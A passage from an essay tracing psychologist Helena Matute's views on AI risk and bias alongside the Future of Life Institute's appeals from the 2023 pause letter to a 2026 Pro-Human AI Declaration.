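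Matute's statements are again consistent with both sides. Her wish for safeguards before riskier uses of AI is close to the argument for a pause. But according to the Universidad de Burgos, in her Burgos lecture she asked for a deep, calm debate in universities about how the arrival of AI would affect people psychologically. She wanted lawyers, psychologists, doctors, economists and ethicists to take part as well as engineers.

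Matute's later experiments give some reason to doubt that education would be enough, since warning people about AI bias did not reliably stop them from following a system's mistakes. A short warning is much less than the education Oliver had in mind, but regulators would probably also need to require more accurate systems.

### After the letter

The laboratories did not adopt the six-month pause. In October 2023, a month after it would have ended, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a letter calling for three policies in the United States. Its subtitle was *On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*, so by then the institute was giving present harms as much prominence as emerging threats.

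In its *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September 2025, the institute returned to the danger that Oliver and Coeckelbergh had considered speculative. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the signatories feared economic upheaval, threats to civil liberties, loss of human control and even extinction. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

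In 2023 the institute asked laboratories not to go beyond the level of an existing model for a minimum period. In 2025 it called for a ban on building one kind of system, to be lifted when certain conditions were met rather than on a set date.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence but covers much more of what the critics had asked for. Its signatories oppose AI monopolies and want companies to be liable for the harm they cause. They also want chatbots tested for safety before release, "like drugs", the same comparison Carles Sierra made in 2023. Several clauses are close to Matute's concerns. They would require an off switch for powerful systems, forbid AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states, and require designs that "empower, rather than enfeeble" users. However, no clause mentions bias.

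Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, signed the declaration, along with 904 other people and 313 organisations. No known evidence shows that Matute signed this declaration or the superintelligence statement.

Matute has made no known comment on the letter's effects or on these later appeals. She continues to speak in public, mainly about errors of human judgment. In September 2026, El Correo's *Escepticismo en el siglo XXI* (2026) announced a talk by her in Bilbao on scepticism in the twenty-first century. On 19 October she was in Pamplona to explain how preconceptions lead people to find what they want rather than what is real, and why trusting whatever is most familiar can be a mistake. In *Helena Matute, psicóloga*, an interview for Diario de Navarra, she told Rubio (2026) that "we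 all have biases", including the people who study them.
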